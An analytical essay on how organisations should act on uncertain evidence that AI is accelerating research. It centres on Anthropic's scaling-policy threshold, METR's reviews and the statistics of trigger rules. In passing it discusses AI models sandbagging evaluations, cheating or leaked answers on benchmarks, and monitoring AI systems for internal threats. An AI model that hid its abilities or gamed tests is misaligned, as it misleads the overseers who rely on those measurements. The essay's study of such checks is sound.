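Some organisations promise to act when a measurement crosses a threshold, rather than weighing each new result separately. Anthropic has such a threshold for automated research in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling more dangerous models. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the threshold is reached if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles, so that the company makes two years' worth of ordinary progress in one.

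A doubling is enough only if automated research plausibly caused a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. Anthropic also has to compare its pace with both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. These comparisons protect against a misleadingly slow starting period, which may have inflated the 1.9-fold estimate.

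In its November 2026 review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. It still found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which serves as an early warning. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed it by then.

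"Plausible" therefore seems to have meant less than an even chance, but readers can't tell whether it meant 10% or 45%. Someone deciding whether to tighten security might do nothing at 10% but a great deal at 45%. A fixed vocabulary like the one used in climate assessments, which ties each term to a probability range, would have helped.

The speed-up of 1.97 that METR calculated for the August report also shows the problem with any rule that triggers at an exact number. Suppose that estimate was as uncertain as METR's later range of 1.3 to 3, treated as a 95% interval on a logarithmic scale. An estimate of 1.97 would then leave a 47% chance that the true figure was above 2, and an estimate of 2.03 would leave a 53% chance. A rule based only on the estimate would give opposite answers for almost the same evidence.

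A better rule could start with a small response at a 20% chance that the line has been crossed and add stronger ones at 50% and 80%. It could also require a second measure, though this helps less than it appears to. If two measures each have a 16% chance of a false alarm and their errors are independent, both will give a false alarm about 2.5% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, that rises to about 10%. Requiring both also makes a real acceleration easier to miss.

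On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, Anthropic had written in the documentation for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The two statements are compatible because the filing was about the company's direction and the documentation was about a single model. Cotra, quoted by thezvi, had already concluded from METR's findings and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have met the threshold.

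Zinner gives a good reason for allowing expectations to count. A benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind the models is finished, so a company that waits for the trend will act late. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had recognized a past acceleration only after it happened.

But outsiders can't check an expectation they can't see. Anthropic's filing doesn't identify the future models, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. The evidence Anthropic had redacted from METR's assessment also included its forecasts. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a further report on the company's pace and its position against the policy. Thezvi endorses journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion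 that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators considering a costly law would have a strong reason to do that.

How a company responds to crossing a threshold matters as much as where the threshold is set. Anthropic's policy includes plans to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for threats from staff or from AI systems. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company also planned to have security strong enough to stop the world's best-resourced hackers. But in the filing it said only that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Without a deadline for each response, a company can cross its own threshold and then debate what to do.

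The company can also change the threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi observes that the threshold definitions, once simple, have become more detailed, and argues that companies should honour their thresholds even if they are tempted to change them after crossing them. More detail can fix a bad definition, and the extra baseline in the current one looks like an improvement. A company that wants people to believe a change is an improvement could keep applying the old definition until an outside reviewer has approved the new one.

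### When progress is faster than checking

Critics of strict standards can fairly object that good evidence takes time. METR published its review on 5 November, 113 days after the date by which it thought the threshold might have been crossed. If Anthropic was working at twice its old pace, it made more than seven months of ordinary progress in that time. Replicating a time horizon on new tasks could easily take longer, and after a four-month wait, a forecaster would be looking at models with horizons about twice as long.

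Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, editors of the International AI Safety Report, explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they added shorter updates in 2025. Since that January, the best score on the FrontierMath benchmark had risen from about 10% to about 25%, and models trained to reason at length had gone from a novelty to a routine tool. A quick update on a few questions is a sensible compromise, but it may include results before their errors are found. Epoch AI later found errors in FrontierMath that made the exact percentages unreliable, although scores really were rising fast.

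Evaluators can save time by doing only as much work as their claim requires. According to METR's note on its method's limits, its researchers did the least work they could to establish a robust result in 2025, because making and timing tasks was so expensive. This was reasonable for estimating a long-run trend, but it became a problem when people used the same data to compare neighbouring models.

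Decision-makers can also plan much of their response before a result arrives. A foundation might decide in January that if two largely independent measures both run well ahead of its forecast, it will move a tenth of its uncommitted budget to projects that finish within a year, and review the change after six months. It could then act within days of the second result, and would find it harder to invent a reason to ignore unwelcome news. The review would limit the damage from a false alarm.

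Fixed rules work badly when circumstances change in ways their writers didn't foresee. A rule written around METR's 2025 suite would have failed when models reached the top of it, and a rule based on GPT-5.6 Sol's score would have needed a policy on cheating. Someone therefore needs the authority to override the rule, but that authority brings back some of the freedom to make excuses that the rule was meant to remove.

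### Warnings and assurances

Some people would also reject a single standard of proof because a missed danger can be much worse than a false alarm. The arithmetic supports them. If ignoring a real danger costs L, responding to a false alarm costs C, and the response would fully prevent the danger, it is worth responding when the probability of danger is above

C / (C + L)

If L is nine times C, the break-even probability is 10%. Someone giving a warning then needs to show only a 10% chance of danger, while someone arguing for doing nothing must show a more than 90% chance of safety.

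Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows how hard the second task is. It concluded that the company's models posed very little risk of automating research in a catastrophic way. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the models had saturated most of the company's autonomy tests, so Anthropic judged their abilities mainly from a survey of 16 employees. Even if all 16 had given the same answer, up to 17% of similar employees could have disagreed, at 95% confidence. METR's original review found that the report did not adequately support its low-risk conclusion. A survey this small is a weak basis for an assurance, though that doesn't mean the models were dangerous, and METR had other evidence about them.

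Anyone who cites a low score as evidence of safety also has to rule out that the model was hiding its ability. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR checked for this in GPT-5. It used AI to review the model's reasoning, and the review suggested that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR also obtained OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" about whether the measurements could be misleading. A high score needs a different check because the more likely problem is cheating or leaked answers.

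Precaution justifies acting on a lower probability of danger, but it doesn't make a poor measurement informative. If GPT-5.6 Sol would have produced a reading of 270 hours whether or not it could do such long tasks, the reading shouldn't raise anyone's estimate of the danger. People who treat every alarming number as a warning will also find it harder to get attention for a better-supported warning.

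An early date is not always the cautious assumption, either. A safety researcher who abandons a five-year project because of a false alarm leaves the world less prepared if AI arrives in ten years. Acting and not acting can then both do harm, and L in the formula may not be much larger than C. The case for precaution is much stronger for a company deciding whether to improve its security, because better security is useful on nearly any timeline.

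Weaker evidence can justify reversible steps, within limits. Suppose a danger would do 90 units of harm, and a permanent change that prevents it does 30 units of harm whether or not the danger is real. The change is worthwhile if the probability of the danger is above 33%. A short delay might do only 2 units of harm but prevent a tenth of the danger's harm, or 9 units, which makes it worthwhile above 22%. The threshold doesn't fall further because the delay also prevents much less harm than the permanent change.

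Anthropic has since announced steps of this kind. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. He wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. The postponement probably wasn't a response to the threshold, since Anthropic had already disclosed in October that it was postponing training by more than a month, two weeks before it declared the threshold met.

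Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives the sceptical view of these steps. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see training begin. The 14-day rule exempts safety work, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies. The criticism matters even if Anthropic is sincere, because a competitor deciding whether to slow down too needs to know that the pause is real. Outside evaluators with access to training records could solve much of this.

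Reversible steps and advance rules are not enough if the only adequate response is large and hard to undo. An international agreement to halt frontier development would take months to negotiate, and governments could not test it with a two-week trial. They could prepare by agreeing on inspections, measurements and legal powers before the evidence is strong. But if the danger were a year away, they might have to either act on evidence that doesn't meet the standard for such a commitment or act too late.
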